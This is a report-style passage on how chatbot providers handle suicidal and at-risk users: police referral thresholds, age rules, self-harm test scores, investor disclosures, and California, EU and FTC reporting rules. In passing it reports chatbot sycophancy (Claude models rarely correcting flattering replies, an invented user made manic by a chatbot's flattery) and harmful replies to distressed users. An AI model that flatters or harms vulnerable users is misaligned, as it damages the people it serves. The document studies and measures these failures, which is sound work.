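OpenAI has changed its rule on violence. In June 2025, its software flagged a user in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described gun violence, and some recommended telling the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold for doing so and banned the account. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police say the same person killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

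In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the banned user had a second ChatGPT account, which the company found only after the user's name became public. She also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referral more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and she said the company would have reported the banned account under the new criteria. DW quotes an apology from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for not alerting the police.

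One missed case is a strong reason to re-examine a threshold, but it isn't enough to set a new one. A lower threshold will catch more people who are planning violence, but it will also send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Outsiders can't judge that balance without knowing how many accounts OpenAI flags, how many it reports and how many reports turn out to be unfounded. O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" but did not specify any figures.

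### Age limits

Anthropic excludes minors rather than offering them a different version. Users of Claude.ai must confirm that they are at least 18, and if someone mentions being younger, a classifier flags the conversation for review. Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. In December 2025, it was also developing a classifier for subtler signs of age.

By excluding minors, Anthropic avoids having to decide what is suitable for a 13-year-old. But a determined teenager can still tick the box confirming they are an adult, and those who get in receive the adult version. The rule also gives them a reason to hide their age, because a 15-year-old who reveals it during a crisis could lose the account. Anthropic does not explain how it would handle that case.

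OpenAI allows users aged 13 and over. Since August 2026, it has placed users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. This version restricts sensitive content and reminds users to take breaks, and parents can set hours when it is unavailable. OpenAI's rules also bar it from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. Adults placed there by mistake can leave by verifying their age with an outside company.

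ChatGPT's age estimation is meant to catch teenagers who claim to be adults. Common Sense Media tested it with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages about topics like middle school and summer camp, and sometimes gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teenage version. The software also considers how long an account has existed and when its owner uses it, so a longer test might have had a different result. Even so, a stated age of 13 should have prompted a check.

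Google offers parental controls for younger children who use Gemini, and Meta has published an approach to AI safety for teenagers. Common Sense Media rates the version of Gemini for under-13s "high" risk and Meta AI "unacceptable".

xAI admits users from 13 and has a children's mode. Its acceptable use policy, dated January 2025, prohibits using Grok to promote harm to human life, including the user's own, although some modes allow sexually explicit content. Grok also offers companion characters, which raise a problem that a ban on promoting harm does not settle. A user may be so attached to a character that its advice to seek help elsewhere feels like abandonment, and the policy contains no specific guidance for that situation.

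In December 2024, after several families had sued, Character.AI introduced a separate model for under-18s, filters on what they could send and receive, and a notice after an hour of continuous use. In October 2025, it announced that it would bar under-18s from chatting with its characters from 25 November, though they could still read old conversations and make images and videos. Because of later events at the company, it is uncertain what will happen to these rules.

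On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, citing high costs and possible liability from lawsuits. It had agreed to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million. That month, 40 attorneys general called for protections for any consumer data sold in the bankruptcy. By November, 42 had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It also said that the service will keep running and that users' data will pass to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s.

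The sale shows a privacy risk that is usually left out of the debate. People decide what to confide based on one company's promises, but another company can end up with their conversations. A new owner may also keep the name but change the safeguards, so a record of Character.AI's policies should include the owner as well as the date.

### The providers compared

The dates in the table show when a policy was announced, or when someone last described or tested it. The entries for Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek mostly date from February 2026, so anyone relying on them should check the companies' current pages first. The last column lists stated policies with no public evidence that they work, or with evidence that they have failed.

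| Provider | Response to suicidal users | Alerts to other people | Age rules | Not shown to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Stays in the conversation, gives helplines, moves sensitive chats to safer models (Oct 2025) | Linked parents (Sept 2025, extended Aug 2026); adults' chosen contact (May 2026); police for threats to others (Apr 2026) | 13+, with a separate version for teenagers (Aug 2026) | Parent alerts and age estimation failed in tests (Sept 2026); no adoption figures for chosen contacts (Sept 2026) |
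| Anthropic (Claude) | Compassionate reply; classifier triggers a helpline banner (Dec 2025) | None described (Dec 2025) | 18+; disables minors' accounts (Dec 2025) | No figures on use of helplines or on minors found (Dec 2025) |
| Google (Gemini) | Policy is to redirect to crisis resources and stop (Feb 2026) | No police referral for self-harm known (Feb 2026) | Parental controls for children aged 13 and under (Feb 2026) | Gemini gave a long reply in a published example (Feb 2026) |
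| Meta (Meta AI) | Entry covers only Llama, whose filters developers can switch on (Feb 2026) | No police referral for self-harm known (Feb 2026) | Published approach for teenagers (Oct 2025) | Llama's filters do not show how Meta AI responds (Feb 2026) |
| xAI (Grok) | Gives crisis resources (Feb 2026) | No police referral for self-harm known (Feb 2026) | 13+, with a children's mode (Feb 2026) | Referrals reportedly inconsistent (Feb 2026) |
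| Character.AI | Filters and a separate model for minors (Dec 2024), before it barred them from chatting (Nov 2025) | Not in the Partnership on AI comparison (Feb 2026) | 18+ for chatting with characters (Nov 2025) | No figures on how many minors the ban keeps out (Nov 2025); bankrupt (Oct 2026), with the auction sale of the platform awaiting court approval (Dec 2026) |
| DeepSeek | No mention of self-harm in terms of use (Feb 2026) | No police referral for self-harm known (Feb 2026) | Refers to each country's age laws (Feb 2026) | No published safety framework to test (Dec 2025) |

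OpenAI has the most documented failures in the last column partly because it has announced the most safeguards and testers have examined them most closely. A short entry in that column is not evidence that a chatbot is safer, because a provider that announces fewer safeguards has fewer that can be found to fail.

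## What each provider publishes about harm

Outsiders know about failures like these mainly because testers looked for them. Providers hold much better records and release parts of them in at least seven forms.

A prevalence estimate, such as OpenAI's percentages of users in distress, counts warning signs. Test scores count bad replies, usually in conversations that the company wrote or selected. Many appear in system cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model. A crisis protocol describes how the company intends to respond when a user seems suicidal. Transparency reports count the company's own actions, such as banning accounts. Accounts of particular incidents, including replies to lawsuits, come closest to describing an injury, but companies tend to write them only after a case becomes public. Companies whose shares trade in the United States must also warn investors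 about risks to the business.

The table gives one dated example of each kind, not always the latest. Where an entry is marked "Not searched", the company may or may not publish something of that kind.

| Kind of disclosure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI and Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence estimate | Share of weekly users (Oct 2025) | Share of conversations (2026) | None as of May 2026 | Not searched | Not searched |
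| Scores on suicide and self-harm tests | Yes (July 2026) | Yes (Dec 2025) | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| System card | Yes (Sept 2026) | Yes (July 2026) | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Written crisis protocol | Not searched | Yes (undated; online by July 2026) | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Transparency report | Not searched | Yes, without self-harm figures (July 2026) | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
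| Account of an incident | Letter on the Tumbler Ridge shooting (2026) | Not searched | Statement on the Gavalas lawsuit (2026) | Not searched | Character.AI: comments on the Setzer lawsuit; xAI: not searched |
| Risk statements to investors | No duty while private (Sept 2026) | No duty while private (Sept 2026) | Yes (to Sept 2026) | Yes (Jan 2026) | Not searched |

In these documents, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the total number of users who died, attempted suicide or needed hospital treatment.

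Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page, last updated in July 2026, lists 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of the year. It also lists 398,000 appeals, about one in ten of which succeeded, and 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. It gives no figures on suicide and self-harm, only a link to the company's protocol.

The protocol contains no figures either. Anthropic describes the helpline banner and explains that its software also looks for users who want to help someone else in distress. Under separate internal procedures, staff assess how specific and imminent the danger is when a warning comes from outside, for example from another user. Anthropic does not explain what staff can do after that, so someone who warns the company about a relative cannot tell from the protocol whether anyone will act. The company could presumably count the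 banners it shows and the outside warnings it receives, and publishing both numbers would reveal nothing about any user.

### Two sets of scores from 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI scored a new version of GPT-5 at 91% on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the August version. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages from users at clear risk, in 86% of longer conversations, and in 91% of real conversations that had already gone wrong. These results are still the clearest example of scores that look comparable but are not, although both companies have since released several models and the scores no longer apply to what users get.

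| | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Anthropic, single messages | Anthropic, longer conversations | Anthropic, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 91% | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Material | Conversations chosen because models tend to fail on them | Invented messages | Scenarios of varying severity | Users' real conversations with older Claude models |
| Standard | No reply that OpenAI's policies disallow | Appropriate reply | Appropriate reply, including clarifying questions and help that is not overbearing | Appropriate reply despite earlier bad ones |
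| Grader | Language models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Setting | Not stated | No system prompt | No system prompt | No system prompt |

The two scores of 91% come from similar tests, but the tests may not have been equally hard. The *GPT-5.1 System Card* describes OpenAI's worst-case tests as typically very long conversations that contain undesired replies from the company's past models. Anthropic's stress test also made each model continue from an older model's replies. Each company used its own older models, so if one company's older models made worse mistakes, its new model faced a harder test.

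The standards also differ. OpenAI's announcement presents its scores as compliance with "desired behaviors", which suggests that a reply must be good to pass. A companion document, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, gives what are evidently the same results for two other subjects, mental health and emotional reliance, but defines a pass as the absence of content that OpenAI's policies disallow. A curt reply with a helpline number could presumably meet that standard and fail Anthropic's test of longer conversations, which also penalises a model for refusing too much.

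Scores also depend on who grades the replies. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose two clinicians grade the same 100 replies and disagree about 25 of them. If one is always stricter, their scores for the chatbot will differ by 25 points. If the disagreements run equally in both directions, the scores will hardly differ. A five-point gap between companies that used different graders could therefore come from the graders rather than the chatbots. OpenAI's clinicians also found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm than the older GPT-4o, but the company did not publish the share of answers they judged undesirable.

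Anthropic ran its tests without Claude.ai's system prompt, so the scores describe the model alone, and the chatbot may do better. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether its tests used a system prompt.

Even Anthropic's own three scores can't be compared directly with one another. The company calls the stress test harder than ordinary long conversations, but Opus 4.5 scored higher on it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Opus 4.1 scored lower. Comparing models within one test is safer. Almost all of Opus 4.5's improvement over Opus 4.1 was in the longer conversations, where the share handled appropriately rose from 56% to 86%. On single messages, Opus 4.1 had already responded appropriately 97.2% of the time, barely less than Opus 4.5.

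OpenAI estimated the improvement both in tests and in live conversations, so comparing the two estimates provides another check. The failure rates below are 100% minus the published scores.

| Subject | Failures in tests, August to October version | Fall in tests | Estimated fall in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
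| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests predicted the improvement well for suicide and self-harm but overstated it for the other two subjects. OpenAI had only just written those tests, and a company that watches a particular test while training a model can easily raise the score by more than it improves the chatbot. That may have happened here, but the live estimates also have errors, so this is only a suspicion.

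Companies sometimes publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic, for example, gave its models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of them, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference to training that made Opus warmer and less inclined to push back. The 10% is hard to interpret because the company did not select conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. On a separate test with simulated users, Opus 4.5 was far less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. A rival that published only results from tests with simulated users would look better than Anthropic even if its models were equally sycophantic.

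### Later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives scores for seven models on the same difficult self-harm conversations. The share of acceptable replies rose from 92.6% for GPT-5.1 to 98.7% for GPT-5.4, fell to 91.7% for GPT-5.5, and recovered to 94.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship. The share of unacceptable replies therefore rose more than sixfold from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, from 1.3% to 8.3%. OpenAI says the new models perform much like earlier ones, except on gore. It gives no sample size with the scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change is due to chance.

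These scores can't be compared with the 91% from 2025. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change, and that readers should generally compare only scores within the same table. It also ran the tests without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT.

More usefully, the same card includes a forecast of bad replies in ordinary use. OpenAI took a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. Software then labelled the new replies. OpenAI forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of all replies. At the lower rate, every billion replies would include about 200,000 such replies.

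That forecast is close to the number an outsider would want, but it has gaps. Because only the last reply was replaced, it cannot show how a conversation with the new model would have developed over several weeks. The sample excludes conversations with images or audio, as well as all conversations from users who do not let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI accepted a one-in-ten risk of a false alarm for each category and did not correct for checking several categories, so the fall may be partly due to chance. Still, if a provider published such a forecast for every model, and later the rate it observed, others could check how accurate its forecasts were.

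OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two months later. The company reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance in conversations with simulated users, where software plays a distressed person and reacts to what the model writes. OpenAI grades every reply in these conversations, but only the last reply in its standard tests. The score is the share of replies that comply with its policies, so a conversation with 99 harmless replies and one disastrous one would score 99%. For suicide, the share of conversations with no serious failure would be a better measure.

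The Astra card also covers separate tests for users under 18, in six categories that include self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the results are closer to what a teenager would see. Astra improved on its predecessor in all six categories.

Some announcements give only the size of an improvement. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that new safety features had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gave no score before or after. If that means the share of safe responses grew by half, it could have gone from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It cannot have started above 67%, because it would then have ended above 100%. On this reading, the earlier system failed in at least a third of these deliberately hard cases.

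Anthropic has also reported declines in its cards. For Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it acknowledged "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and said changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. It reported mixed results for the later Mythos 5.1, which gave undesirable replies to harmful single messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, though the system prompt again helped. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, to be about as good as its predecessor on user well-being, although its replies were sometimes too long and detailed when the aim was to reduce harm.

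A fix in Claude.ai's system prompt protects people who use Claude.ai, but not necessarily those who use another company's chatbot built on the same model. Comparisons of providers therefore need to record whether each score comes from testing the model alone or with the chatbot's system prompt.

### What companies tell investors

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, and must disclose "material" risks in their filings. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. OpenAI and Anthropic, as private companies, did not have this duty. Misleading statements can make a registered company liable, so in principle its filings should be more candid than a blog post.

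In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the filings cover the harm AI systems do. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, and merged duplicates. They also collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations or "overreliance and unsafe use". On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, the main model agreed closely with a human coder (kappa 0.92 and 0.89).

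The team checked whether a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before an incident began, and whether it disclosed that risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself. The team could do this for only 1,901 incidents. Most of the others involved no company registered with the SEC, and a few hundred lacked a filing from before or after the incident.

| Risk type disclosed | Incidents | Share |
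|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

The study counts half of the incidents as disclosed, which is generous because a general sentence about the right type of risk was enough. In November 2024, Gemini told a student to die. The study counts that incident as disclosed because Alphabet disclosed that type of risk both before and after it. Investors would learn little new from the broad phrases that Alphabet's filings repeat, such as "risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies". When the researchers checked a sample of the disclosed incidents, only five of Alphabet's 27 matched a passage about the same kind of system or use.

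The study covers every kind of AI, including Tesla's cars, so its 50% figure is not specific to chatbots. Its results for overreliance and unsafe use are the most relevant to chatbots. Companies had not disclosed this type of risk in well over half of the incidents. Tesla disclosed it for driver assistance, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely did not disclose it for their chatbots. Of the 38 disclosed incidents in the wider category of human-computer interaction, 35 matched only passages about harm to the company itself, such as lawsuits or lost revenue.

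That follows from the legal test, which is whether the information matters to investors. A death matters to them if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a loss of customers large enough to affect the share price, and for a company of Alphabet's size almost no single case will. Ruth, the invented accountant who became manic after weeks of flattery from a chatbot, never sued. Her illness cost the provider nothing, so the provider did not need to tell investors about it.

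The share of incidents in which the company had not disclosed the relevant type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Lessons from particular incidents do not explain this change. When a company began to disclose a new type of risk, it had experienced an incident of that type in the previous year only 6% of the time. Most companies added their warnings in the period after ChatGPT's release, whether or not they had experienced an incident. After an incident involving a risk the company had already disclosed, its next filing usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

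Allmendinger and colleagues caution that a missing risk type does not show that a company broke the law, since the risk may not have been material. They also had to leave out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents in their data than any registered company except Alphabet. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to file risk statements if it sold shares to the public, but the study suggests that these would add little to what is known about injured users.

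### The case for sharing more

Researchers have asked providers for anonymised data on adverse events, which in medicine means harm that occurs during or after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. For chatbots, this would mean a record of each reported death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency, with the model involved, the length of use and what the safeguards did. Researchers could use these records to see whether reports cluster around one model or feature, though not to prove that a chatbot caused the harm. Outsiders now have to guess at such patterns from lawsuits and a support group's web form.

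Privacy is the most serious objection to disclosure, and OpenAI also cited it as a reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Removing a name from a transcript does little to protect someone who has described their job, town and divorce. Even a table can identify someone if it has one entry for a 13-year-old in a small state. These risks apply to transcripts and very small numbers, but not to a national total of banners shown or cases reviewed. As a middle option, a provider can give outside researchers only totals, as Anthropic did in its pilot, but the researchers then cannot check those totals.

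Lawsuits give companies another reason to say little. Anything a company publishes about a death can become evidence against it, and it may be unable to discuss sealed transcripts, such as those in Adam Raine's case. These constraints explain silence about a pending case. They are a weaker excuse for withholding totals, although a lawyer could use those too, to show that the company knew of a danger. Legislators could bar the use of companies' reports of harm in court. Companies would then be more willing to write them, but bereaved families would lose evidence, and it is not obvious that the exchange would be worth it.

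The third reason is that the measurements are unstable. OpenAI warned that its estimates of users in distress "may change materially" as its methods improve, but it published them anyway, which suggests that instability need not prevent disclosure. The instability is a reason to publish the method and error rates along with the estimates. When a provider changes its classifier, it can run the old and new versions on the same week of conversations and publish both results, so that readers can compare estimates from before and after the change.

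Companies also have a reason to withhold figures that they are less likely to mention, which is that the first to publish attracts the news coverage. OpenAI's percentages led to stories about more than a million suicidal users a week, and at least one story doubled the figure. Companies that published nothing had no figure to misquote. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a provider that discloses can expect to look worse than those that don't.

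Public disclosure has reduced harm elsewhere. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit that named AI companies and published their error rates, after which the companies narrowed the gaps in how well their systems worked for different groups. In both cases, the published figures measured harm or errors directly, which gives a company much more to improve on than a general warning to investors does.

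Providers lack some of the data researchers want. When a user dies, the company sees only that the account has become inactive, as it does when someone switches to a rival. It learns of the death from a relative, a lawyer, the police or a journalist. Researchers could realistically start by asking each provider how many such reports of harm it receives, broken down by type of harm, month and model, and how many people used each model. Without the user counts, the most popular chatbot would nearly always look the most dangerous. Even with them, comparisons would be skewed, because a provider that makes reporting easy will receive more reports than one that makes the form hard to find.

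## What the law requires providers to report

Starting in July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots in California must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state must publish the data. Regulators and courts elsewhere can obtain far more detailed records, but the public may never see most of them.

### California's yearly report

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot platform to users in the state. A system counts as a companion chatbot, however the company markets it, if it gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots that only do customer service, business tasks or technical help, video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental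 health, and simple voice assistants.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all meet that definition. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide to a later statute with the same wording, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. But a provider that considers itself exempt might not file a report, so a missing report will not show that a chatbot had no users in crisis.

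SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content, and it must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish details of the protocol on their websites, as Anthropic already does. From 1 July 2027, they must also report three things every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention:

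- how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year;
- their protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation;
- their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions".

Read literally, the last item describes cutting off the conversation, but OpenAI and Anthropic both want their chatbots to keep talking to a user in crisis. Companies will probably read it as a ban on harmful replies.

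The first reports will cover 2026, so a referral from January 2026 will become public about 18 months later, as part of a total. A report may include only the three items listed in the law, so a company that wants to disclose its number of users, or the deaths it knows about, has to publish them elsewhere. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but do not have to report the results.

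That requirement made more sense alongside what an earlier draft required. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyzes the bill as it stood in July 2025, when operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal ideation in users and how often the chatbot brought the subject up. Independent auditors would have checked each platform regularly, and operators would have published a summary of the results. Legislators removed both counts and the audits before the governor signed the bill in October.

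The only proposed figure about the chatbot's own conduct was the number of times it brought up suicide. Direct questions about suicidal thoughts, which suicide prevention training recommends, would have counted the same as suggestions of suicide.

### The referral count as a measure

A rise in referrals can be good news, bad news or neither. The number depends on how many users express suicidal thoughts, how many of them the classifier finds, how many other people it flags by mistake, and how often each person sees a referral:

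referrals = (users with suicidal thoughts × recall + other users × false-alarm rate) × referrals per person flagged

Suppose provider A has 10 million users, of whom 1% express suicidal thoughts during the year. Its classifier finds half of them and flags nobody by mistake, and A shows each flagged person one referral. The other invented providers in the table each differ from A in one respect.

| Provider | Difference from A | Referrals reported | Suicidal users who got no referral |
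|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| B | Finds 90% of suicidal users | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| C | Has 18 million users | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| D | 1.8% of users express suicidal thoughts | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| E | Wrongly flags 0.4% of other users | About 90,000 | 50,000 |
| F | Shows each flagged person 1.8 referrals on average | 90,000 | 50,000 |

Providers B to F would look the same in California's data, although C and D miss nine times as many suicidal users as B. A ranking by fewest referrals would put A first, even though B is plainly better.

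Telling these providers apart would take four more numbers. The number of users would identify C, which made 0.5 referrals per 100 users while the others made 0.9. The number of different people referred would identify F, which referred only 50,000. Precision, the share of flagged people who were suicidal, would identify E, where it was only 56%. Recall, the share of suicidal users who were flagged, would separate B from D, because 90,000 referrals imply 100,000 suicidal users at 90% recall but 180,000 at 50%. An auditor could roughly compare recall by running every provider's classifier on the same test conversations.

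Even with all four numbers, nobody could tell whether D's chatbot attracts people who are already suicidal or makes them worse. That would require data on bad replies and injuries, which SB 243 does not require providers to report. Ruth, the invented accountant, would add one referral to her provider's total, but the provider would not have to report her mania.

The law also leaves some counting decisions to the companies, so two companies could count differently and both believe they had complied. It does not specify whether a helpline number in the chatbot's own reply counts as a notification or only a separate banner does. It also does not specify whether to count only Californians. If each of the roughly 1.5 million ChatGPT users who may show signs of suicidal planning received one referral a week, the worldwide total would be 78 million a year. If 2% of users were Californians, the state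 total would be about 1.6 million.

Comparing one company's counts over time is safer than comparing companies, but the comparison still has to account for user growth. The growth in ChatGPT's weekly users from October 2025 to September 2026 would alone have raised its referrals by at least a quarter. A company that wanted to avoid bad publicity could also lower its count by making its classifier less sensitive.

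Another Californian bill would produce better data. As amended in April 2026, AB 1988 would require a warning after a user's first credible expression of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a person had reviewed the conversation. According to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Companion Chatbots* (2026), operators would have to record every such expression they detected, the length of each pause and any action they took, and report this information yearly from 2028. Those records would show what happened after detection but would leave out users whose expressions of intent the operator failed to detect.

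### Adam's Law and other state laws

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin in July 2027 and apply only to operators that allow users under 18. An operator that excludes them, as Anthropic does, mainly has to check ages and publish how it does so.

Adam's Law brings back independent audits, but only of child safety. According to the text CalMatters (2026) reproduces, the first audits are due by January 2029, with further audits every two years. Companies with revenue under $500 million, which probably include most makers of companion chatbots, are exempt until 2032. Within 90 days of receiving an audit, a company must post a "high-level summary" on its website. It must also send a fuller summary to California's Attorney General, who can obtain the whole report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential.

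Earlier drafts of the bill would have required more disclosure. Auditors would have sent their reports directly to the Attorney General, who would have published a yearly report on them. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Companion chatbots* (2026) warned in May that the yearly report would bring major costs. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) had called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless it was amended. Either cost or lobbying by business groups may explain why legislators dropped the yearly report.

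When a child is in credible and imminent danger, California's chatbot law requires the operator to either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that operators will have to alert parents to threats of self-harm, but that is only one of the two options. A company could comply without sending any alerts, so the number of alerts would not measure how many children were in danger.

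A less noticed rule may matter more to investigators. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Operators must also give outsiders a way to report incidents, and the Attorney General must open a complaints channel by 2028. But Adam's Law does not require operators to tell the state about such a death, or the Attorney General to publish the number of complaints. These rules do not cover adults such as Jonathan Gavalas.

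New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect suicidal ideation, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are not talking to a person. Operators do not have to publish a protocol or report any figures. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, a narrower test than California's, which depends on what a chatbot is capable of.

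State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Colorado passed a law that Eichen and Leong describe as requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Age rules may protect children, but they do not produce data on harm.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

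The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring reports of injuries. Its definition of a serious incident is similar to the OECD's and covers deaths and serious harm to health.

Providers of "high-risk" systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring and exam grading but not general conversation, so it doesn't cover most chatbots. A chatbot sold as a medical device could count as high-risk. The reporting duty was supposed to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

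Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This could cover a suicide linked to ChatGPT or Gemini. But the duty applies only to the model's developer, so a company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model does not have to report a death linked to it, and the developer may never hear of the death. Developers do not have to report warning signs or near misses, and the authorities do not have to publish the reports they receive. Reporting also depends on the developer accepting that its model led to the harm, and a company that denies this in court is unlikely to admit it to a regulator.

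California also has an incident law for advanced models, SB 53. It is aimed at catastrophes, such as a developer losing control of a model, so one person's suicide would not normally qualify as a reportable incident.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. They were Alphabet, Character Technologies (which ran Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic and the maker of Replika were not on the list.

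The FTC asked how the companies test and monitor for harm before and after release, and what they do to reduce it. It also asked how they make money from users' engagement, approve characters, enforce age limits and use personal information from conversations. The answers could show whether each company counts injuries at all, which outsiders cannot currently tell.

The agency used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. It does not appear to have published any findings by December 2026. An earlier FTC study of social media and video services took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. At the same pace, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

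The FTC has since begun a separate investigation, described in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October 2026, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation may reveal little about users in crisis because it responds to concern about the most advanced models in general.

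### Government lawsuits and internal records

State governments can also demand records by suing. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. OpenAI replied that it has age-specific protections that "many other AI products lack" and that no system can be perfect.

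The eight states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Under these laws, a state can usually win by showing that a company misled the public about its product, without proving that the product caused a particular death. A win for the states would therefore be weak evidence about any individual case.

The lawsuits may be more useful for the documents they uncover. During discovery, a stage of an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant records and answer questions under oath. A plaintiff can ask for the full chat logs, internal test results, staff messages about a launch, and the classifier's flags on a user's account. Discovery could settle the dispute over the chats that Suzanne Adams's estate says OpenAI has withheld. It could also produce totals that no company publishes, such as how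 many reports of deaths a provider has received.

Courts commonly let a company mark the records it hands over in a lawsuit as confidential, so that the other side's lawyers can read them but not share them. The public usually sees a record only when someone files it unsealed with the court or uses it at trial. Most cases settle before trial, and the settlement may require the plaintiffs to return or destroy what they received. The case over Sewell Setzer's death settled, so what Character.AI and Google knew will not come out at trial.

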